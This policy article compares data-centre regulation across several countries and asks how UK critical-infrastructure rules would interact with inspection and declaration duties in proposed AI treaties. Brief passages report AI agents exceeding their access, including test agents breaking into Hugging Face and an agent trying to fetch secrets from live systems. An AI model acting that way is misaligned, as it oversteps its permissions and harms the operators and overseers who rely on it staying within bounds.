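# Data centres as critical national infrastructure and the transparency an AI treaty would require

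## What critical-infrastructure status and treaty transparency mean

Critical national infrastructure (CNI) consists of facilities, systems and services whose loss or compromise would seriously harm essential services, national security or the functioning of the state. It includes energy and water systems and, in the United Kingdom since September 2024, data centres. Researchers and campaigners have proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) under which states would tell one another where their largest data centres are and admit inspectors to them. No agreement in force appears to impose such duties.

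A campus planned at Blyth, in Northumberland, illustrates how critical-infrastructure status and treaty transparency could apply to the same site. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Hewitt, 2026), puts its cost at £10 billion and its size at up to ten data centres, with 400 full-time jobs on site. A company might fill some of those buildings with chips for training AI models, and the United Kingdom might later join an agreement that caps the computing power each party may use for training. The British government would want the site to keep running through power cuts and cyber attacks, and would want few people to know the layout of the electrical plant. Another party to the agreement would have no reason to take British figures on trust. It would want to know that the site exists and how many chips it holds, and to send inspectors occasionally.

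Both wishes are reasonable. Whether they collide depends on what each set of rules requires, and of whom.

### Critical national infrastructure

The UK government's *Public Summary of Sector Security and Resilience Plans 2018* (2019) describes national infrastructure as the systems on which daily life depends, and critical national infrastructure (CNI) as the part without which the country could not function. The official definition of CNI is in *Critical National Infrastructure*, a web page from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises on protecting such sites. It covers the critical elements of infrastructure, including the essential workers who run them, whose loss or compromise could have either a "major detrimental impact on the availability, integrity or delivery of essential services" or a "significant impact on national security, national defence, or the functioning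 of the state". For the first criterion, the government takes account of loss of life and of economic and social effects. NPSA adds that not everything within an infrastructure sector is critical, so a small server room does not qualify merely because it belongs to the same industry as the Blyth campus.

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the designation of data centres as critical national infrastructure on 12 September 2024. It was the first new designation since the space and defence sectors gained the status in 2015. *Designating UK data centres as critical national infrastructure*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, counts 13 other sectors with the status. The UK government's press release that day, *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, promised a dedicated team of senior officials to monitor threats, priority access to security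 agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and coordinated access to the emergency services after an incident. If attackers hit a data centre that held critical patient records, ministers would intervene to ensure that hospitals had contingency plans. The status also covers the cloud operators that use the buildings, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

Nearly everything on that list is a service the state provides to operators. Binding duties on operators required legislation, and the government had announced earlier that summer that it intended to introduce a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The reasons Kyle gave concern stored data: photographs on phones, NHS records and financial information. His main example was the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, which disrupted software at 60% of GP practices. A faulty software update caused that incident, and protection around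 a data centre would not have prevented it. The announcement does not mention artificial intelligence.

An AI data centre that only trains models therefore fits the official definition less neatly than a site that hosts hospital records, because a week-long outage would not cause patients to miss appointments. The case for treating it as critical rests more on national security and the functioning of the state, and the government has since made that case outright. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) argues that, as AI becomes integral to the NHS and defence, the country cannot rely entirely on overseas infrastructure. It estimates that the national interest will require 6 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centre capacity by 2030. Hewitt puts the current capacity of all British data centres at about 2 GW.

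Other labels can attach to the same building, and CNI status implies none of them:

- Planning status settles whether and where a developer may build. Hewitt notes that data centres can opt into the regime for nationally significant infrastructure projects, under which a minister decides the application in place of the local authority.
- Classified military status attaches to sites that do secret work for the armed forces or the intelligence services, and a commercial data centre does not acquire it by becoming CNI.
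- Protection under the law of armed conflict depends on whether a building is a civilian object or, through its contribution to military action, a lawful target, whatever its own government has called it.

Planning policy is the least settled of these. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026), which applies to England, is open for consultation until 8 January 2027. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reports that the draft contains a "presumption of consent", under which ministers would seldom refuse a project because of harms remaining after mitigation. Under the Covenant itself, a voluntary scheme, data centres that count as "strategic" and pass its tests can get help with a grid connection. A data centre can be CNI without being part of the scheme.

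The *Public Summary* also counts as national infrastructure some sites that are not critical to any essential service but need protection because they could endanger the public in an emergency. Its examples are civil nuclear and chemical sites. International inspectors already visit sites of both kinds, under nuclear safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention, so protected status is evidently compatible with some form of international inspection. However, Britain's designation of data centres is based on what the country would lose if they failed, while supporters of an AI agreement are concerned about the danger they could pose when working normally.

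### AI data centres and treaty transparency

Data centres are warehouse-like buildings full of computing equipment. Hewitt distinguishes four kinds: those that one organisation runs for itself, those that rent space to customers, cloud providers' very large centres, and AI data centres, which specialise in the high-performance computing that AI development needs. The equipment in AI data centres is mostly processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. To train a large model, a developer links thousands of these chips and runs them together for weeks or months.

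An agreement that limits AI has to limit something outsiders can verify. Advanced chips are easier to track than software, because anyone who holds a trained model can copy it onto a drive and carry it away. The chips are expensive physical objects that few companies can make, and in the numbers that matter they need a large building, a heavy power supply and cooling equipment.

A site's power supply gives a first estimate of how many chips it could hold. The government has set aside its AI Growth Zones for data centres on the scale of 500 megawatts (MW). The Covenant expects new facilities to achieve a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or better, which means that at least one of every 1.3 units of energy entering the site reaches the computing equipment. At exactly 1.3, a 500 MW site has a rated IT load (the electrical power it can supply to its computing equipment, excluding cooling) of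 500 ÷ 1.3, or about 385 MW. If we assume that each chip, together with its share of the server and the network, takes between one and two kilowatts, the site has room for between 190,000 and 385,000 chips. An outsider who knows only the power supply is therefore left with an uncertainty of a factor of two, and cannot tell whether the chips are training a new model, answering questions from the public or sitting idle.

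Treaty transparency is what a state must let other parties or a treaty body know, see or visit so they can check its compliance. A treaty body is the international organisation or secretariat that receives the parties' statements and carries out inspections. An agreement could require three things for a data centre.

An AI treaty could require the state to declare the Blyth data centre. A declaration is a formal statement, made to the other parties or the treaty body, of what facilities exist, where they are and what they contain. For Blyth, it might include the coordinates, the rated IT load and the number and type of chips.

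A treaty could also require the state to leave the site open to observation or inspection. Observation from a distance relies on national technical means, a diplomatic term from the Cold War for a state's own satellites and other remote sensors when it uses them to check another state's compliance. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to verify each other's compliance in this way, not to interfere with each other's sensors, and not to impede verification through deliberate concealment. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its substations and cooling plant, but they cannot show what type of chip it uses or what work it is doing, so checking those requires inspectors on site. The parties can limit what inspectors see by agreeing on managed access, in which the host covers certain equipment or keeps visitors to a set route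 to protect secrets unrelated to compliance.

The most contentious demand would be that the state refrain from hardening the site with blast walls, reinforced roofs, burial or other physical changes that make it harder to damage or enter. A government gives up some secrecy when it accepts declaration and inspection, but here it would have to leave a building exposed to attack. Burial interferes with observation, so a ban on it can pass as a transparency measure. A blast wall does not reduce what an inspector can learn, so a ban on blast walls has little to do with checking compliance. Some who write about AI and deterrence want data centres to stay vulnerable because they think a state that fears a rival's AI project should be able to disable it.

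British policy already expects operators of protected infrastructure to share a good deal of information with the authorities. According to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026), the Covenant's security test involves secure computing for the NHS and other public services, cyber standards above the baseline, and information-sharing with the government and the National Cyber Security Centre. This information stays with British authorities, whereas a treaty would send some of it abroad, possibly to states whose intelligence services the protection is meant to keep out.

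### When two rules conflict

Lawyers disagree about how incompatible two rules must be to count as conflicting. The fullest official treatment is *Fragmentation of International Law* (Koskenniemi, 2006), the report of a study group of the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law. The report sets out a strict notion of conflict and a wider one.

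In the strict sense, two rules conflict when a party cannot comply with both. Wilfred Jenks took this view in a 1953 article, where he distinguished "conflict" from mere "divergences" between treaties. For example, a statute that forbids anyone to reveal a data centre's location to a foreign government would conflict with a treaty that requires the state to declare that location to every other party.

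In the wider sense, two rules also conflict when a party can obey both but one frustrates the aims of the other. Suppose a security agency tells operators to roof over their cooling plant as protection against drones, while a treaty relies on satellites to count the cooling units. The count fails even though nobody has broken a rule. Koskenniemi adopts this wider sense, defining conflict as a situation in which two rules or principles suggest different ways of dealing with a problem. He reasons that applying law always involves interpretation and a choice between possible meanings, so looking only for logical contradictions would miss much of what lawyers do.

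The case for the strict notion of conflict is that it is hard to abuse. Almost any two policies interfere with each other somewhere, so under a looser notion a government that dislikes inspections could call every inconvenience a conflict. The two senses also need different remedies. A strict conflict requires changing one of the rules or adding an exception, such as a disclosure gateway, a legal provision that allows otherwise protected information to go to a named recipient for a named purpose. If one rule merely frustrates the other, engineers and inspectors may be able to find a practical solution, such as giving the treaty body a meter reading instead of the satellite's view of the roof.

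Permissions are harder to classify. If British law allows an operator to build underground and a treaty forbids it, the operator can respect both by building above ground, so there is no conflict on Jenks's test. In a 2003 book that Koskenniemi cites as the most in-depth discussion, Joost Pauwelyn argued for a broader definition under which a permission can conflict with a prohibition. His definition seems to fit this case better, since the treaty would remove a choice that British law had deliberately left open.

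Infrastructure protection rules and an AI agreement can conflict even if a government classes the first as security law and the second as technology law. Koskenniemi rejects the argument that such classifications keep rules apart. He points out that labels such as "trade law" and "environmental law" only describe a treaty from the viewpoint of some interest, and that a treaty on shipping chemicals by sea belongs under several at once. For two rules to conflict, it is enough that they lead to incompatible results when applied to the same facts.

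Rules can overlap without conflicting, however. In the *Southern Bluefin Tuna* arbitration of 2000, Japan argued that a 1993 fisheries convention had displaced the general 1982 law of the sea convention, but the tribunal held that both applied. The study group's conclusions, in the United Nations record of its work, distinguish cases where one rule helps to interpret another from cases where a choice must be made between two valid rules. An operator that must keep one equipment inventory for a British regulator and another for a treaty body can probably use one to fill in the other.

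The commission had in mind pairs of treaties, which bind the same state in the same way, but the secrecy statute would bind the company that runs the Blyth site, while the treaty would bind the United Kingdom. Parliament could amend the statute whenever it chose. Until it did, a site manager might face prosecution for letting an inspector in, and the state would be in breach of the treaty if the manager turned the inspector away.

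## What the status requires of data centres

Critical-infrastructure status does not by itself oblige a British data centre to do anything. The House of Commons Library noted in the August 2025 edition of its briefing that designation introduced no new requirements. In its policy paper on data centres, updated in March 2026, the government acknowledged that the sector still had "no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience" eighteen months after Peter Kyle's announcement.

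The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would impose the legal duties. In early December 2026 it was near the end of its passage through Parliament but was not yet law.

### What designation changed

Designation brings the services Kyle announced and also exempts data centres from the planned power cuts that grid operators impose when demand threatens to exceed supply. Before 2024, the government had granted the status case by case to some data centres that hosted sensitive data. The Library quotes the law firm Mishcon de Reya, which thought it "somewhat optimistic" to claim that the wider designation would protect data centres from cyber attacks.

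The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed a statutory framework in a 2023 consultation, *Protecting and enhancing the security and resilience of UK data infrastructure*. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the department, treated designation and regulation as separate steps in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres* (2026). He wrote that the government had designated data centres as critical national infrastructure and was legislating to introduce "proportionate regulatory oversight".

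Until that legislation takes effect, a data centre's duties depend on who runs it and for whom. Under the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, telecoms, transport and utility companies must secure the data centres they run themselves, and cloud providers must secure theirs. A company that rents out space owes its customers whatever the contract specifies. Many operators design to a scale from the Uptime Institute, an industry body. Its lowest tier allows 28.8 hours of downtime a year and its highest allows 26 minutes. No British law requires a data centre, as such, to register with a regulator or obtain a licence.

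One planned duty would apply directly to critical infrastructure. In December 2026 the Cabinet Office announced, in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware cyber attacks*, that it would ban CNI providers from paying ransoms to criminals who lock or steal their data. The ban is planned as part of a National Security Bill. The announcement gives power stations and transport hubs as examples but does not mention data centres, so whether the ban covers them will depend largely on how the legislation defines a provider.

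### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Bill would amend the NIS Regulations so that running a data centre above a certain size counts as an essential service, as supplying water or electricity already does. The threshold is a rated IT load of 1 MW, or 10 MW for an enterprise data centre, which serves only its owner's IT needs. If each AI chip needs one to two kilowatts, as assumed earlier, 1 MW is enough for 500 to 1,000 chips and 10 MW for 5,000 to 10,000. A site large enough to interest the parties to an AI treaty would be far above both thresholds.

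The Bill's definition of a data centre service does not depend on what the chips compute. It covers the provision of a physical structure for housing, connecting and operating IT equipment, together with its power supply, cooling, security and resilience systems. A site that only trains AI models is therefore within scope, even though no hospital depends on it. According to Mondaq's legal briefing *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the duties apply wherever the operator is established, provided it delivers the service in the United Kingdom.

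There has been some disagreement over which data centres the definition should cover. Microsoft asked Parliament to exclude those that a cloud provider runs solely to deliver its own cloud services, because the company would otherwise be regulated twice for the same operations. Baroness Kidron proposed to widen the definition. Her amendment, listed in UK Parliament's *Running list of all amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would let the regulator include a data centre of any size if an incident there would be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or on daily life.

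The regime would generally cover data centres run by or for the Crown, but would exempt services provided by MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and services that handle "secret" or "top secret" data for the government.

**Registration.** Ofcom, which already regulates telecoms and broadcasting, would regulate data centres. Within three months of being designated an operator of an essential service, a company would have to give Ofcom its name, address, contact details and nominated representatives, and afterwards report significant changes. This designation is a legal step under the NIS Regulations, separate from the 2024 announcement. The company would not initially have to report its number of chips or, apparently, its exact rated IT load. Ministers could require further categories of information through secondary legislation, and Ofcom could use an information notice to demand what it needs to check compliance.

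**Risk management.** Operators would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the network and information systems their service relies on. They would also have to prevent incidents where possible and limit the effects of those that occur, so that the service continues. In the government's case study in the policy paper, two data centres serving an NHS trust failed during a heatwave in July 2022. The failures took down most of the clinical IT systems at three hospitals, and the trust spent £1.4 million on unplanned technology costs. Cooling able to cope with a British heatwave would presumably count as proportionate. For less obvious cases, operators will have to wait for a statutory code of practice and for regulations that may set out more detailed duties, including on physical security.

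The duties could also extend to operators' suppliers. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* explains that regulators would be able to designate a supplier as critical if disruption to its goods or services would be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life. That might include a firm that maintains cooling plant for several large sites. Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* that ministers have also floated a power to stop operators from buying from risky vendors.

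**Incident reports.** An operator would have 24 hours from becoming aware of a significant incident to send an initial notification, and 72 hours to send a fuller report. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the initial notification identifies the organisation, the affected service and the incident, and the fuller report covers the incident's nature, consequences and likely impact as far as the operator knows them. The National Cyber Security Centre would receive notifications alongside the regulator, which for data centre operators is Ofcom. Business Quarter names the Information Commissioner as the recipient of the full report, but that applies to cloud and managed service providers. The operator would then have to work out which customers the incident has probably harmed and tell them.

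Data centres would have to report some near misses too. The policy paper covers incidents that "could have had" a significant impact on the service or its systems, even if nothing stopped working. In *Cyber security*, Jack Miller of HelmGuard complains that under the Bill businesses would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. His example is an AI agent that tried to fetch secrets from his company's live systems. Both accounts can be correct if the stricter wording applies only to data centres, as the policy paper indicates.

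The House of Lords added a clause on AI agents after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The clause would let the government gather information about incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. Lord Clement-Jones proposed a stronger power, a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. The government resisted, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". A treaty that obliged the United Kingdom to halt a training run would require a domestic power roughly like the kill switch.

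**Enforcement.** Ofcom would be able to demand information, enter and inspect premises, and interview staff. If it found a breach, it could issue a formal notification, direct the operator to take interim security measures, and impose fines, including daily fines while the breach continued. As introduced in November 2025, the Bill set the maximum fine for serious breaches at the higher of £17 million and 4% of worldwide turnover, and for lesser breaches at the higher of £10 million and 2%.

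The government introduced the Bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025. MPs gave it a second reading on 6 January 2026, carried it over into the new parliamentary session and passed it on 16 June. According to UK Parliament's page on the Bill, the Lords gave it a second reading on 14 July and considered it in committee on 1 and 3 September. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter gives 7 December as the date for the Lords to consider the Commons' amendments in reply. On 4 December, the law firm Macfarlanes' *Portfolio Company Briefing* (2026) still described the Bill as in its final parliamentary stages.

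The two Houses have to agree on one text before the Bill can receive Royal Assent and become an Act. Operators will not owe the new duties immediately after that, because the government plans to bring the data centre provisions into force later through secondary legislation. It has also left several details to those regulations, including what makes an incident "significant".

### The Covenant and official guidance

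The Data Centre Covenant of 28 October 2026 requires more than the Bill, but only of developers who want government help in getting grid power. Legal 500 reports that a Ministerial Control Centre, chaired by the Minister for AI, will help "strategic" projects that pass the Covenant's five tests move to the front of the grid queue. The government has not yet defined "strategic". A developer that fails a test breaks no law but loses its claim to this help, and grid queues are so long that the help may decide whether a project goes ahead.

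Besides the cyber standards and information-sharing described earlier, the security test involves planning for disruption with suppliers and taking part in government exercises (Woollacott, 2026, *Data Centre Covenant*). The environmental test would make useful information public, because HM Treasury expects data centres to publish annual reports on their energy and water consumption. Suppose a 500 MW site reports using 3 terawatt-hours in a year. Over 8,760 hours, that is an average draw of about 340 MW. At a power usage effectiveness of 1.3, about 260 MW of that reaches the computing equipment, or roughly two-thirds of the site's rated IT load of 385 MW. A foreign analyst would learn that the site was busy for most of the year, but not what it was doing.

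Physical security is still mainly a matter of guidance. The National Protective Security Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre have published joint advice for owners and users of data centres, covering the perimeter, the data halls, staff, suppliers and the "meet-me rooms" where telecoms companies' cables join the building's network. It advises customers to ask, for example, whether a data centre can demonstrate diverse power supplies and backup power. The National Cyber Security Centre also advises CNI organisations to set minimum security requirements for their suppliers, which can include data centre providers. A bank or a hospital can make this advice binding on a provider by writing it into their contract. An AI developer that owns its data centre has no such customer, so until the Bill takes effect it can largely decide for itself whether to follow the advice.

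### How other countries regulate data centres

Other governments use different criteria to decide which data centres to regulate. Some use electrical capacity, while others use the size of the company or the importance of its customers. The choice of criterion determines whether a site used only for training AI models has any duties.

| Regime | Who is covered | What operators must do | Who is told |
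|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (not yet law on 4 December 2026) | Sites of at least 1 MW rated IT load, or 10 MW if they serve only their owner | Register, manage risks, limit disruption | Ofcom and the National Cyber Security Centre, within 24 and 72 hours; affected customers |
| European Union: NIS2 Directive (in force; some national laws late) | Medium-sized and large companies that provide data centre services to others | Manage cyber and physical risks to their systems | National authority or response team, within 24 and 72 hours, with a final report after a month |
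| Singapore: Digital Infrastructure Bill (passed 7 October 2026) | Major data centres, by revenue or a capacity of at least 10 MW | Hold a licence; meet standards for security, recovery and energy efficiency | Licensing authority; cyber authority after incidents |
| Australia: Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (in force) | Commercial providers that serve governments or hold important data for other critical infrastructure | Register assets; run a risk management programme | Home Affairs for the register; the Australian Signals Directorate within 12 or 72 hours of an incident |
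| China: critical information infrastructure regulations of 2021 (in force) | Operators that sector regulators identify | Set up a security unit, vet key staff, test systems yearly, submit sensitive purchases for review | Sector regulator and police, within an hour for more serious incidents |
| United States: no dedicated regime | Data centres as part of the information technology sector | Few sector-wide federal duties | Federal cyber agency within 72 hours, once its reporting rule takes effect |

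Two European Union directives cover data centres, and NIS2 imposes more on them than the Critical Entities Resilience Directive does. The latter deals with physical threats such as sabotage and natural disasters, and lists data centre providers among the entities that a member state may identify as critical. But it exempts digital infrastructure from most of its obligations because NIS2 already covers the sector. A provider identified as critical still becomes an "essential" entity under NIS2, whatever its size, and is therefore supervised more strictly.

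NIS2 applies fully only once a member state has written it into national law, and France is two years late. The European Commission has asked the EU's Court of Justice to impose a lump-sum penalty and daily fines, according to ChannelNews' *La transposition de NIS 2 de retour en débat à l'Assemblée nationale* (2026). The French National Assembly adopted a bill at first reading on 17 November 2026, by 464 votes to 64. The bill would create a single portal for reporting incidents and set fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities, according to ChannelNews' *L'Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026). It still has to go to a joint committee of the two chambers.

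Singapore has gone furthest in writing rules specifically for data centres. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence under its new law, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. A data centre must have one if it needs at least 10 MW of electrical capacity or if its average annual revenue from users in Singapore reaches S$100 million. The licence conditions cover physical security and recovery from fire, flood, power cuts and misconfigured systems. The regulator can fine a company up to S$1 million or 10% of its turnover in Singapore. Licensing gives the state more control than registration does, because a company without a licence cannot lawfully operate. Some members of parliament worried that the requirements would send investment to neighbouring countries.

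Australia's 2018 Act puts more weight on a data centre's customers than on its capacity. It covers a commercial data storage or processing provider that serves a government, or that knowingly handles business-critical data for the operator of another critical asset. The provider's risk management programme must address cyber, personnel, supply-chain, physical and natural hazards. In China, sector regulators decide which systems, whatever their size or customers, would seriously endanger national security, the economy or public welfare if they failed or leaked data, and then notify the operators.

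The United States has no separate critical-infrastructure sector for data centres, which fall mainly under information technology, one of the 16 sectors that federal policy recognises. Congress passed an incident-reporting law for critical infrastructure in 2022, but the duty to report begins only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's final rule takes effect. Data centres come closest to a distinct federal status in permitting. A July 2025 executive order offers faster permits to qualifying data centre projects, including those that need more than 100 MW of new power for AI work, but imposes no resilience duties on them.

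The British bill would cover a 200 MW data centre that a company owns and uses only to train its own models, and so, it seems, would Singapore's capacity threshold. NIS2 probably would not, because its preamble excludes data centres that a company runs for its own purposes. Australia's Act would not cover it either, because the data centre does not serve the kinds of customers the Act requires. In China, coverage would depend on a regulator's decision. The regimes that measure electrical power are therefore a better match for an AI treaty, though they were written with outages in mind.

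### Three kinds of duty

The duties in these regimes fall into three kinds: keeping the service running, keeping outsiders out, and telling the national regulator.

All the regimes in the table except the American one impose some duty to keep the service running or to protect the systems behind it. Singapore's rules on recovery from floods and power cuts are the clearest example, and the British and European continuity rules have the same aim. Measures such as a spare chiller or a second grid connection hide nothing from an inspector, so an operator should be able to comply without affecting what another state can learn about the site, unless it does so through physical hardening.

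Duties to keep outsiders out are more varied, because they can concern burglars, hackers, foreign investors or people seeking sensitive information. China has the most extensive set. It requires background checks for staff in key posts and forbids anyone to probe the systems for weaknesses without authorisation. Singapore makes physical security a condition of the licence, Australia includes it in the risk programme, and NIS2 requires companies to protect the physical environment of their systems. In Britain the detailed physical measures are still advice, although ministers can already block acquisitions under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, as Narayan pointed out. In the United States, reviews of foreign investment can have a similar effect, but there is no general federal rule on the physical security of data centres.

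These duties are the most likely to cause trouble for a treaty, because operators would see an inspector from another treaty party as an outsider with a legal right to come in. Where the protection consists of guidance, as it largely does in Britain, officials could revise it to allow inspections, without going to Parliament. If the protection is a licence condition or a statutory prohibition, somebody would have to change the rule or write an exception.

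Operators already have to tell regulators much of what a treaty declaration would need, such as a site's location and electrical capacity. Australia's register records each asset's location and operator, but the government is not allowed to publish the register. Singapore cannot apply its capacity threshold without knowing roughly how much power a site needs. Ofcom will know which companies say they run sites above 1 MW, and can ask for a site's exact capacity if it needs that to check compliance. The work should be manageable, since the government's policy paper reports that ten operators control two-thirds of Britain's live capacity.

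Some of the best data comes from environmental law. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with a capacity above 500 kilowatts to report their energy performance and water use every year, as the House of Commons Library notes. The directive's detailed rules also require them to report each site's location and installed IT power. These rules cover in-house data centres too, so a private training site that NIS2 probably wouldn't cover still has to report.

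None of these regimes routinely collects the number and type of AI chips. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies with very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In Britain, ministers could probably add chip numbers to Ofcom's list through secondary legislation, if they could justify this as part of regulating resilience.

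A British declaration drawn from Ofcom's records would also omit the exempt intelligence and classified sites, which other parties would especially want to know about. Sharing the rest with countries such as China would raise a separate difficulty, because the government has undertaken to limit international sharing under the Bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, as Telecompaper reported in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

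## What proposed AI agreements would require of data centres

No agreement in force appears to impose transparency duties on AI data centres. The Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and contains no such duty. The United States and China began a formal dialogue on AI in September 2026, but its known results are modest. The detailed proposals for what an agreement would require of data centres come from researchers.

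### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China announced their AI dialogue in late September, in statements that ChinaTechNews.com quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, after President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council used "AI". The statements otherwise largely agree. The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits, talk again by the end of November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

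China and the US had already held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Both men also lead the tariff negotiations, so AI has so far been an item in trade diplomacy.

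Bessent described what he expected from the next round in a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides would compare how they test advanced models before release and alert each other directly to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that no public statement explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. Unlike a limit on training, such a channel can work without either government knowing where the other's data centres are.

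Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Access to data centres would hardly help, because an inspector there cannot tell whether an officer approved a strike.

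The Taiwanese report gave 27 November as the date of the next round. Neither government seems to have published a result by early December. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent remotely. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Washington would have to change its current policy to accept an agreement that sent inspectors into American data centres.

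### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a complete draft treaty, with a commentary on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Their draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt lasting decades, if necessary. Readers who think the risk is much lower will find many of the draft's demands disproportionate.

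The draft limits how many arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations or FLOP, a training run can use. Article IV would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than near-frontier models used in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and smaller ones would be free of oversight. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of existing models, since nobody can recall the copies in circulation.

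These limits would be worthless if a developer could train a model on unmonitored chips, so the draft would require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building would exceed the limit.

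The choice of 16 follows from the speed of the chips, because an unmonitored cluster that small would be too slow to break the main ban in a reasonable time. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them can perform about 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate, they would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. Real clusters would take longer because they run well below their maximum speed.

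At the other end of the scale, a 500 MW site of the kind described earlier would have room for at least 190,000 chips. If they were H100s running at half their maximum speed, they could perform 10^24 operations in about three hours. An inspector who visited twice a year would almost certainly miss a run that short, which helps explain why Scher and colleagues want continuing access.

The limit would also cover far more buildings than the United Kingdom's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. On the earlier assumption about power per chip, 16 chips need at most 32 kW, about a thirtieth of the lowest capacity that the Bill would cover. Ofcom's register would therefore omit many of the clusters that the United Kingdom would have to declare, such as a cluster of three servers in a university laboratory.

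#### What Article V demands of a site

Article V contains most of the duties that concern buildings:

- **Register.** Within 120 days, each party would give the treaty body a list of its covered clusters, with the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It would update the list at least every 90 days.
- **Consolidation.** Each party would move its covered clusters into declared facilities, and into fewer of them if the treaty body asked.
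- **Access.** Inspectors would have to be able to reach the sites. Scher and colleagues suggest a maximum of 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.
- **Separation.** Parties would try not to keep AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers.
- **Movement.** Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the treaty body's approval, except in an emergency. Broken chips would count as working ones until somebody destroyed them under supervision.

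Most of these duties would be easy to meet at Blyth, which is a short drive from Newcastle's international airport. The separation rule might even ease the tension with critical-infrastructure protection, because if AI chips are in one building and patient records in another, inspectors have no reason to enter the building that hospitals depend on. The movement rule is more awkward, because an operator that wanted to shift work to a second site after a flood could move the software freely but would need prior approval to move the chips unless the emergency exception applied.

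Scher and colleagues considered monitoring only newly made chips, or only those that owners volunteered. They rejected both options because the danger depends on the total number of unmonitored chips, and because each government would assume the other was hiding some. They expect large data centres to be fairly straightforward to verify, since intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. If so, declaring a large site would reveal less to a rival state than its owner might fear. Small clusters are harder to find, and their draft agreement would have intelligence agencies and police look for them by combining supply-chain records, power-consumption data, tip-offs and inspections.

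#### Inspectors and the treaty's governing council

Before a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computing involved. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing. This would apply in every country that joined, so a company training a medium-sized model at Blyth would need written approval from a Chinese official working inside a data centre that the British state protects partly against foreign intelligence services.

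The draft has some safeguards for secrets. Inspectors could not remove storage devices or data from the site, and the treaty body's staff would read training data under supervision, with a log of who had seen what. However, the treaty body could also ask for copies of the model during and after training. These copies seem a more serious risk to secrecy than the visits, because the trained model is the most valuable thing in the data centre and anyone who stole a copy would no longer need access to the site.

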